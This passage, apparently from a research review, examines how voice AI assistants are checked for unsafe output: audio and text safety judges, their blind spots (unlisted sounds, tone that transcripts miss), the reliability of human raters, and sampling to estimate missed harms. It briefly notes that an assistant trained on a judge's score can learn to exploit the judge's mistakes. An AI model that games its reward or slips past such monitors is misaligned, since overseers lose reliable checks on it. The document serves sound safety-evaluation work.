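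Zhu and colleagues' safety judge is a single model of this kind. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes another, which takes text, images, video and audio and gives a written explanation of its verdict. By October 2026, *Omni-UBench* (2026) was testing several more, built by fine-tuning general models such as Qwen3-Omni. A fair test would require training one of these models on AudioGuard's data, and also asking an untrained judge about the voice, the sounds and the words in three separate prompts.

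### Speed, noise and thresholds

AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording on average, compared with 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3 and 2.5 for GPT-Audio. But Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor and used the other two over the internet, so part of the difference is network delay and the load on those models' servers. Two smaller audio-language models, Gemma 3n and Audio Flamingo 3, were faster than AudioGuard, at 0.8 and 1.0 seconds.

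Even 1.4 seconds is long for a live conversation, because the user would have heard the beginning of the reply by then. A developer could run the sound detector on short pieces of audio as the assistant produces them, as OpenAI did with its voice check. The transcript path is harder to speed up because a text judge needs enough words to interpret a sentence.

AudioGuard was fairly robust to noise. When Kang and colleagues mixed background noise into the voice-content recordings, AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.793. Gemini 3's accuracy hardly changed, but it was low even without the noise.

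The thresholds mattered much more. Kang and colleagues set every threshold to the same value and averaged the accuracy over the three AudioSafetyBench tests:

| Threshold | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.358 |
| 0.3 | 0.823 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 |
| 0.7 | 0.809 |
| 0.9 | 0.404 |

Accuracy is reasonably stable across the middle of the threshold range, so the result doesn't depend on choosing an exact threshold. But accuracy gives missed violations and needless blocks equal weight, which few developers would do. A developer worried about sexual content in a child's voice might accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss. To choose a threshold, that developer would need to know how many violations AudioGuard misses and how many harmless recordings it blocks at each setting, but Kang and colleagues report only the combined accuracy.

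Separate detectors also let a developer use a different pretrained network for each job. Replacing AudioGuard's speaker network with a larger general speech network raised accuracy on voice-content combinations to 0.853 but lowered it on non-speech sounds to 0.863. Gains of one or two points might not justify the extra computing needed to run both networks.

### Writing the tone down for a text model

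AudioGuard has no label for tone, so it can't detect a sneer. Two other projects try to capture tone by measuring it or describing it in writing, then giving the result to a text model. Both judge the general quality of replies, not their safety.

Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, built a judge called TRACE from existing tools. These tools transcribe each spoken reply, score it for emotions such as anger and sadness, estimate its sound quality and its similarity to various accents, and measure its pitch, loudness and speaking rate. A text model receives these results as a structured list for each of two replies. It compares the replies separately on content, voice quality and delivery, choosing a winner or rating both as good or both as bad.

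A fixed rule combines the three verdicts into one. For SpeakBench, a set of spoken instructions, the reply with better content wins. If content is tied, delivery decides, and then voice quality. For S2S-Arena, where delivery matters more, a reply can't be acceptable overall if its content or delivery is unacceptable.

Chandra and colleagues compared TRACE with a judge that received the audio and one that received only transcripts. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often each agreed with a human annotator, with a last row, calculated from the number of each label, for a judge that always answers "both bad":

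| Judge | SpeakBench, overall | SpeakBench, delivery | S2S-Arena, overall | S2S-Arena, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 61.1% | 21.4% | 47.5% | 37.7% |
| Transcript | 62.7% | 29.8% | 45.9% | 35.4% |
| TRACE | 68.6% | 39.6% | 57.0% | 48.1% |
| Always "both bad" | 17.1% | 77.1% | 57.6% | 55.1% |

TRACE did better than the other two real judges in every column, which is encouraging for the idea of writing the tone down. But the last row shows that all three were weak at judging delivery. The annotator found the delivery of both replies bad in 383 of 497 SpeakBench pairs, so a judge that always gave that answer, without listening, would have matched the annotator's delivery labels about twice as often as TRACE did. On S2S-Arena, TRACE's overall agreement was no better than that of the constant answer.

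TRACE picked out some real winners, unlike a judge that always says "both bad", which would be useless for choosing between assistants. When the annotator preferred one S2S-Arena reply, TRACE chose the same one 73.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the audio judge. But TRACE more often recognised when neither reply was acceptable. It wrongly named a winner in 48.6% of the pairs where both were bad, compared with 70.7% for the audio judge. This ability matters more than ranking in a safety check, because both replies in a pair can be menacing.

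Much of the S2S-Arena result comes from the combining rule. With a simple majority vote among the three verdicts, TRACE's agreement dropped from 57.0% to 40.4%, only 3.3 points above the audio judge with the same vote. Chandra and colleagues chose a different rule for each dataset, and they justified the S2S-Arena rule partly by how often both deliveries were labelled bad in that dataset. A developer with a new product would have to choose a rule without knowing this. Each dataset's labels also came mainly from one student, so TRACE may have matched one person's taste.

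The emotion detector had opposite effects on the two datasets. Removing it lowered agreement on delivery from 48.1% to 32.8% on S2S-Arena, below even the transcript judge's level, but raised it from 39.6% to 46.2% on SpeakBench. Chandra and colleagues attribute changes of up to three points to randomness in Gemini's answers, but both of these changes are larger. An emotion label can evidently help the text model with one kind of request and mislead it on another.

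TRACE has a clearer advantage in cost. Judging SpeakBench with GPT-4o cost $4.16 using TRACE and $12.53 using audio, mainly because OpenAI charges much more for audio input than for text.

### Which description of tone helps?

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what to write down. Its judge scores how well an assistant's reply fits both what a user said and how they said it.

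The researchers first trained detectors for the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. They used recordings of the same sentences spoken in different styles, much as in a same-words test, to keep the detectors from guessing these traits from the words. Whisper transcribed both sides of the conversation, and an audio-language model described the tone of the reply, with instructions to ignore its words. A text model, GPT-4.1, then scored the reply from 1 to 5.

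Three experts scored the same replies. Correlation with their scores, where 1 would be perfect, depended on what the text model received:

| Information about the user | Information about the reply's tone | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | None | 0.757 |
| Correct labels | Emotion label | 0.731 |
| Correct labels | Description in words | 0.776 |
| Labels from the detectors | Description in words | 0.723 |
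| Labels from detectors trained without repeated sentences | Description in words | 0.701 |

gpt-audio, which judged the recordings directly, reached 0.618. The fairest comparison is with the staged judge's 0.723, because gpt-audio also had to work out the user's emotion, age and so on. Separating the steps therefore seems to have helped, although the staged judge also had specially trained detectors.

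Describing the reply's tone to the judge raised the correlation by only 0.019 over giving no information about tone, and an emotion label made the judge do worse than no information. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants mostly sound reassuring, apologetic or professional, tones that don't correspond to emotions such as anger or fear. Most of the judge's agreement with people must then have come from the words of the reply and the labels for the user, so the 0.776 gives a safety team little assurance that the judge would detect a cold or mocking reply.

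The judge also scored real assistants too highly. On emotional requests, it gave three of them between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5, while the experts gave them between 2.4 and 2.7. Its scores for the researchers' scripted and synthesised replies were much closer to the experts'. It still ranked the systems in the same order as the experts except for one swapped pair, but a developer using a fixed pass mark would have approved replies that the experts found poor.

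Describing the tone in words may be the weakest step. *TVPara* (2026) tested whether models can describe how lines are delivered in television series, where speech competes with other sounds. On a scale from 0 to 4, Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of emotion scored 0.74 for single lines, and 0.99 after training on the task. Its descriptions of loudness and pace scored above 2. An assistant's audio is usually much cleaner than a television scene, so its tone should be easier to describe, but a text model can't correct a wrong description.

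### Training an assistant on the judge's score

Yang and colleagues also tested their judge by using it to train an assistant. This is a harder test than scoring fixed recordings, because the assistant can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues first trained Kimi-Audio, an open voice assistant, on example replies. They next wanted to train it with scores from the full judge, which uses the separate detectors, but that judge was too slow. They therefore used the full judge to score up to 320,000 of the assistant's replies and trained a single audio-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to predict the scores. Finally, they trained the assistant on unlabelled speech with GRPO, using the new judge's scores as the reward.

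Training with GRPO raised the full judge's score for the assistant from 3.96 to 4.38. Ten listeners who had not seen the scoring guide also preferred the result, though their average score rose somewhat less, from 4.00 to 4.30. In Shin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rewarding clear speech made a synthesiser sound less natural. Together, the two experiments suggest that a reward that accounts for delivery can avoid some of this damage, even with an imperfect judge.

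The training worked only under certain conditions. An assistant that had learned from just five hours of example replies produced too few good replies to train a reliable new judge, and practising with GRPO didn't help. The assistant's general conversational ability fell sharply when there was no penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The reward also reflected Yang and colleagues' idea of a good reply. Under their guide, a good reply shows sympathy to sad users and caution with children, but recommending a masculine perfume to a woman counts as awkward. An assistant trained on these scores would learn that judgment too. The guide also rewards emotional companionship, which could encourage the excessive warmth that worried Kim and colleagues in conversations about mental health.

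### Unlisted sounds and missing context

A detector can only score sounds against the labels its developers gave it. SoundGuard covers six groups of harmful sounds, including gunfire, crashes and signs of distress. If an assistant produced a convincing emergency-alert tone or the sound of someone retching, all six scores might be low and the recording would pass.

OpenAI's voice check avoids this problem by defining what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A developer whose assistant is only supposed to talk could do the same with sounds and flag anything that isn't speech. That would catch the alert tone, but it would also flag a harmless laugh or breath, and it wouldn't work for an assistant that tells stories with sound effects.

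The meaning of a sound can also depend on the conversation. A scream is appropriate if the user asked for a horror story but alarming in the middle of a recipe. AudioGuard's rules can allow exceptions, because a rule that permits a recording can override one that blocks it. But the rules can only use AudioGuard's scores, and none of those scores measures whether the user asked for the scream.

Someone also has to think of every combination of sound and content. Even if all celebrities count as one label, AudioGuard has eight sound labels and 15 content categories, which makes 120 pairs. These don't cover a laugh after "I'm sorry for your loss" because AudioGuard has no label for laughter.

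Timing can cause errors too, because SoundGuard gives each label one score for the whole recording. Suppose a child character says good night in a story, and an adult narrator later describes a murder. A rule against violent content in a child's voice could flag this recording even though the child says nothing violent. Scoring short segments separately would reduce such errors, but each segment would give the text judge less context.

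A text model can handle context more flexibly than fixed rules. It could recognise the mockery from the conversation and a note that the assistant laughed after offering condolences, without a rule for that case. But TRACE's list of measurements has no entry for laughter, and a short description of tone might not mention it. If kind and mocking deliveries of the same words produce the same description, the text model has to give them the same verdict, just as it would with identical transcripts.

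## What can human listeners measure reliably?

Researchers usually test an automatic judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Yang and colleagues checked theirs against three experts, and Chandra and colleagues relied mainly on one student for each dataset. These comparisons are useful only if the listeners are reliable, and their reliability depends heavily on what they have to listen for.

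### Harm in the words

The share of recordings on which two people give the same verdict can be a misleading measure of agreement. If each of them called 95% of replies safe at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For *LALM-as-a-Judge*, five people each rated 160 of the synthetic dialogues, 100 with an unsafe turn and 60 without. They had both the audio and the transcript, but they didn't know the intended label or which turn GPT-4o had rewritten. On average, a rater flagged 97.2% of the unsafe dialogues and 15.3% of the safe ones, and so matched the labels on about 148 of the 160, or 92.5%. Someone who flagged the same number at random would have matched 54.1%. This gives:

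kappa = (0.925 − 0.541) ÷ (1 − 0.541) = 0.84

The raters flagged 90% of the dialogues at the lowest severity of harm, 96% at the next level and all of those at higher levels. They had more difficulty identifying the type of harm, with a kappa of 0.65 for choosing among the eight categories.

People can evidently recognise harm in the words of a conversation, at least when they can read the transcript as well as listen. Every rater had the transcript, so the study doesn't show how many of these harms they would have caught by listening alone.

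### When harms are rare

A false-alarm rate of 15.3% is tolerable when most of the dialogues are unsafe, but not when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of an assistant's replies are harmful and one of these raters hears 1,000 of them. The rater would flag nearly all of the ten harmful replies, but also about 151 of the 990 harmless ones, so about 94% of the flags would be wrong. Kappa would fall from 0.84 to about 0.10 with the same error rates. A high kappa on a test set full of harmful recordings therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement on ordinary replies.

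Taking a majority vote among several raters can reduce false alarms. If five raters each wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless replies and made their errors independently, the majority would wrongly flag only 2.8%. That would still leave about 28 false alarms for ten real harms.

The raters' errors don't seem to have been independent, though. Ivry and Watanabe measured agreement among all five raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. Independent errors at the reported rates would give an alpha of about 0.71, but it was 0.85. The raters must often have flagged the same safe dialogues, and a majority vote can't correct errors that most of the raters make together.

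Ivry and Watanabe suspect that their procedure encouraged raters to find harm in safe material. Some of the "safe" dialogues may also not have been entirely safe. The creators of the original collection had screened it with Llama Guard, a text classifier, which couldn't detect a hostile delivery. To find out, someone would have to ask the raters what they heard in the dialogues that several of them flagged.

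### Warmth on a four-point scale

The basic form of kappa suits verdicts such as safe or unsafe. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the recordings. The rest comes from differences between raters and from each rater's own inconsistency.

Kim and colleagues used ICC(2,1), a version of the intraclass correlation that describes the reliability of a single rater and counts it as disagreement when one rater consistently scores higher than another. If one rater gives three recordings scores of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 1, 2 and 3, ICC(2,1) is only 0.67, even though both raters put the recordings in the same order.

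In their study of warmth in mental-health conversations, two professional AI testers listened to 30 conversations with gpt-realtime. GPT-4o had scored the transcripts for warmth, and the testers heard the 15 highest-scoring and the 15 lowest-scoring conversations. They rated the warmth of the assistant's voice from 0 (neutral) to 3 (intimate). The intraclass correlation was 0.13, so only about an eighth of the variation in single ratings reflected differences between the conversations.

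Averaging the ratings of more people would help. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability r of one rater and the number of raters k:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.13, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.23. Reaching 0.80, a common target, takes 27 raters. Kim and colleagues estimated that each person would need 2.5 to 3 hours to rate the 30 conversations, so 27 people would need roughly 70 to 80 hours in total.

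That calculation depends on the 0.13, which comes from only two people and 30 recordings. Kim and colleagues give no margin of error, but treating the figure as an ordinary correlation gives a rough 95% range from −0.24 to 0.47. Five raters would be enough if the true value were at the top of this range, but no number of raters would be enough if it were zero.

Agreement can be low even when listeners rate carefully. All the conversations used the same preset voice, and if its warmth hardly varied, there were few differences for the listeners to agree on. Each listener also gave a single score to a conversation of two to four minutes, although both noticed that warmth was concentrated in particular phrases.

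The scale may also have caused some of the disagreement. Raters were told to judge only the voice, but the instructions described the top score with examples such as "promising ongoing presence", which is a matter of wording. One rater might have counted such a promise while the other ignored it. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.50 with GPT-4o's scores for the transcripts, possibly because the listeners were partly rating the words. Choosing conversations from the two extremes also tends to raise such a correlation.

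Listeners may find it easier to compare two recordings than to rate one on a scale. In the test by Jeon and colleagues, people chose correctly about 86% of the time when judging which of two recordings better followed a style instruction. A safety team could have listeners compare the old and new versions of the same reply and allow "no difference" as an answer.

### Hearing emotion when the words are fixed

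Miller and colleagues checked their same-words items by giving students the same pointwise task as the audio judges, with 50 items per student. The five students who judged single remarks scored between 62% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gap between a score of 62% and a perfect score is too large to be chance. With 50 items, a score of 62% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 48% to 74%, so that student may have been guessing. A perfect score implies a true accuracy of at least 93%. The lowest scores came from students who weren't native English speakers, and Miller and colleagues suggest that language background and attention to subtle cues explain much of the variation in scores.

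On the longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user became frustrated, all five students scored between 88% and 92%. No audio judge scored above 54.5% when given one conversation at a time. This is the clearest evidence that people can hear something that current audio judges miss or fail to use. It doesn't show that people find longer conversations easier to judge than single remarks, because few of the students did both tasks.

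| What the listeners judged | Raters and recordings | Words they could read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a dialogue was unsafe (*LALM-as-a-Judge*) | 5 raters, 160 dialogues | Whole dialogue | Kappa 0.84 |
| Warmth of the assistant's voice (Kim and colleagues) | 2 raters, 30 conversations | User's side only | Intraclass correlation 0.13 |
| Reply that suits the user's tone, single remarks (Miller and colleagues) | 5 raters, 50 items each | User's remark | 62% to 100% correct |
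| Reply that suits the user's tone, longer conversations (Miller and colleagues) | 5 raters, 50 items each | Conversation | 88% to 92% correct |

The 0.84 and 0.13 are different measures, so they can't be compared directly. None of these listeners had to decide whether the delivery made an assistant's harmless words unsafe. The students' scores suggest that some people could hear the difference in tone needed for that decision, but not that they would agree on what a safety policy should count as unsafe.

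### Listen first, read afterwards

A transcript can change what listeners hear. The linguist Helen Fraser demonstrated this in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there* (2018), using an indistinct police recording from a murder trial. She chose the phrase "Adelaide bank account" because some syllables in the recording vaguely resembled it. When 76 native English speakers wrote down what they heard, one wrote that phrase.

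Fraser then told 37 of the listeners the phrase and invited them to find it. Twenty-five said they definitely heard it and the other 12 thought they did. Of the 30 who then transcribed the recording again, 24 wrote the full phrase. The suggestion also affected a different part of the recording, where 37% of them now heard the word "bank", compared with 3% of all listeners beforehand.

Suggestion can even lead people to hear words in a sound that may contain none. In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) played 50 students part of an emergency call with four seconds of heavy breathing. No one heard "I shot the prick" unprompted, and phonetics experts for both sides in a murder retrial had agreed that the phrase was wrong. When the researchers suggested it, about half the students accepted it, most with some confidence. After a single suggestion,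 either this phrase or the more plausible "I can't breathe", the number who heard no words fell from 19 to seven.

An assistant usually speaks clearly, so a transcript is unlikely to change how a listener hears its ordinary sentences, though neither experiment tested tone. A transcript is most likely to change what a listener hears in mumbled words and in gasps, screams and other non-speech sounds. Speech recognisers also invent text most often for these sounds. A rater who reads "thank you for watching" while listening to a muffled cry may hear those words in it.

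Showing listeners the correct transcript later may not fully undo the effect of a false one. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, 84% of students accepted "I can't breathe" when it was the first phrase suggested to them, but only 68% accepted it after a false suggestion.

It is therefore safer to have raters listen and record a verdict before they see a transcript. They can then read the transcript and listen again, which may help them catch words they missed, before recording a second verdict. Both verdicts are worth keeping, but measuring how much the sound itself changes verdicts still requires separate groups of readers and listeners.

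### Blinding, background and strain

What listeners know about a recording can also sway their judgment. Kim and colleagues didn't tell their two raters which conversations had high warmth scores, withheld the assistant's transcript and barred them from discussing their ratings until both had finished. Miller and colleagues relied more on trust, giving students an on-screen button that revealed the correct answer and telling them not to press it until the end.

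For a safety check, the developer should also hide the text judge's verdict and the assistant's version from the raters. Raters who know that every recording has passed a filter may expect to find nothing. The developer can check whether they are still paying attention by mixing in some recordings with known answers.

Testing listeners on items with known answers is a better way to judge their accuracy than asking how confident they are, because Fraser and Kinoshita found confidence to be a poor guide to accuracy. A short screening test would be enough to exclude people who can't hear the relevant cue. If the pass mark were 33 out of 50 two-choice items, someone who guessed would pass less than 2% of the time.

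Whether to exclude weaker listeners depends on the purpose of the study. If the aim is to detect every contemptuous reply, it makes sense to choose people who are good at hearing contempt in the assistant's language and dialect. If the aim is to learn how users will take a reply, the panel should resemble the users, including second-language speakers. Some may miss a sneer that a native speaker would notice, while others may hear hostility in an intonation that native speakers find normal.

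Listeners' professional background also affects what they can judge reliably. Kim and colleagues' raters had experience testing conversational systems, which helps in noticing when an assistant has become too intimate but doesn't qualify them to judge whether a cold voice would put off someone with suicidal thoughts.

Harmful audio can also distress the people who listen to it. A reader can skim a violent passage, but a listener has to hear a threat or a scream at full length, perhaps several times. Short sessions, advance warning and the freedom to skip a recording are reasonable protections, and they probably improve the data too, since tired or distressed listeners are more likely to make mistakes. The developer can also limit exposure by assigning additional raters only to recordings that a first listener has flagged.

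### Estimating what a text judge missed

People can't listen to every reply, but a random sample is enough to estimate how much harm a text judge has let through. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 replies, and the text judge flags 200 and passes the other 9,800. The developer picks 500 of the 9,800 at random, has people listen to them and confirms that three are harmful. The estimate is:

missed harms = 9,800 × 3 ÷ 500 ≈ 59

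The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three cases. The exact 95% range for three out of 500 is 0.12% to 1.74%, or 12 to 171 missed harms. If the listeners had found none, the one-sided 95% upper limit would still be 59 missed harms.

A developer who also checks the flagged replies can use the sample to estimate what share of harmful replies the judge catches. If 150 of the 200 flags are correct, the judge caught about 150 of 209 harmful replies, or 72%. Given the range for missed harms, the true share could be anywhere from 47% to 93%. That would be too wide a range for many purposes, but it still gives a developer more information than transcripts alone.

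The range narrows slowly as the sample grows. If 2,000 replies contained 12 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 59, with a range of about 30 to 100. At ten seconds a reply, one person would need about an hour and a half to hear 500 recordings once and about five and a half hours to hear 2,000, not counting the time to write down verdicts.

This calculation should count only confirmed harms. A single rater with a false-alarm rate of 15% would flag about 75 of the 497 harmless replies, and scaling up those flags would put the number of harms the text judge missed at well over 1,000. A second group should therefore hear everything the first listener flags, mixed with recordings the first listener passed so that the group doesn't know which ones are suspect.

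Listeners also miss harms, and rechecking only the flagged replies doesn't recover them. If the first listeners catch only 75% of the hostile deliveries in a set of known test items, the estimate rises from 59 to about 78. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the test items resemble real replies, since listeners may catch an actor's obvious sneers more easily than an assistant's subtle ones.

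The sample also has to be random. Choosing only replies with laughter or long silences would probably reveal more harm per hour and is a good way to collect examples, but multiplying that rate by 9,800 would overstate the total. The developer can sample suspicious and ordinary replies at different rates, as long as they scale up each group separately.

### Ratings and effects

A rating records what a listener thinks of a reply, which can differ from what the reply does to the person it addresses. People may not notice that a voice has persuaded them, and a rater who finds a reply comforting can't tell whether it would make a lonely user more dependent. Researchers measure such effects by randomly assigning people to different versions and comparing what they do or believe afterwards.

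OpenAI used human listeners to measure persuasion when it tested GPT-4o. The participants were all in US states without a competitive Senate race. After hearing an audio clip or having a conversation, they said which party they preferred in a hypothetical contest.

GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the human effect and its conversations 65%, but the percentages use different human baselines, so they don't show that the conversations were less persuasive than the clips. OpenAI put the effect after a week at 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips, both close to zero. It classified the voice's persuasion risk as low under thresholds it had set in advance.

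This result probably no longer reflects what AI systems can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which newer models were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that an AI conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. After one month, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Both studies used written conversations, so they can't show whether a voice would have strengthened or weakened the effect, but they suggest that testing isolated replies would underestimate the influence of a whole conversation.

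Experiments that vary the voice are closer to what a safety team needs. In *The sound of persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. The agents all had the same prompt but a randomly assigned male or female voice. This design can isolate the effect of choosing one voice over the other, but it doesn't hold the words constant, because people may respond differently to the two voices and lead the agent to say different things.

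The same approach could test whether a bored voice makes a crisis-line referral less effective. Researchers could record one referral in a warm voice and in a bored one, play each version to half the participants and ask whether they would call the line. If 55% said yes to the warm version and 50% to the bored one, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rating the two recordings for warmth would take far fewer people, but would not show whether the difference in warmth affected anyone's decision.

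Such an experiment would have to use people who are not in danger, because it would be unethical to assign suicidal callers to a voice that might discourage them. The result would therefore be less certain for people in danger, the users who matter most. OpenAI faced a milder form of this problem when it studied political persuasion, and at the end of the study it played participants clips that argued for the other side.

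Dependence on an assistant is also hard for listeners to measure because it may take weeks to develop. In the trial reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and separately to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Among people told to discuss personal matters, 43.1% of conversations were mainly about emotional support. A trial like this can compare how people's reliance on an assistant changes with an expressive voice and with a neutral one, which raters could not determine by listening to the recordings.
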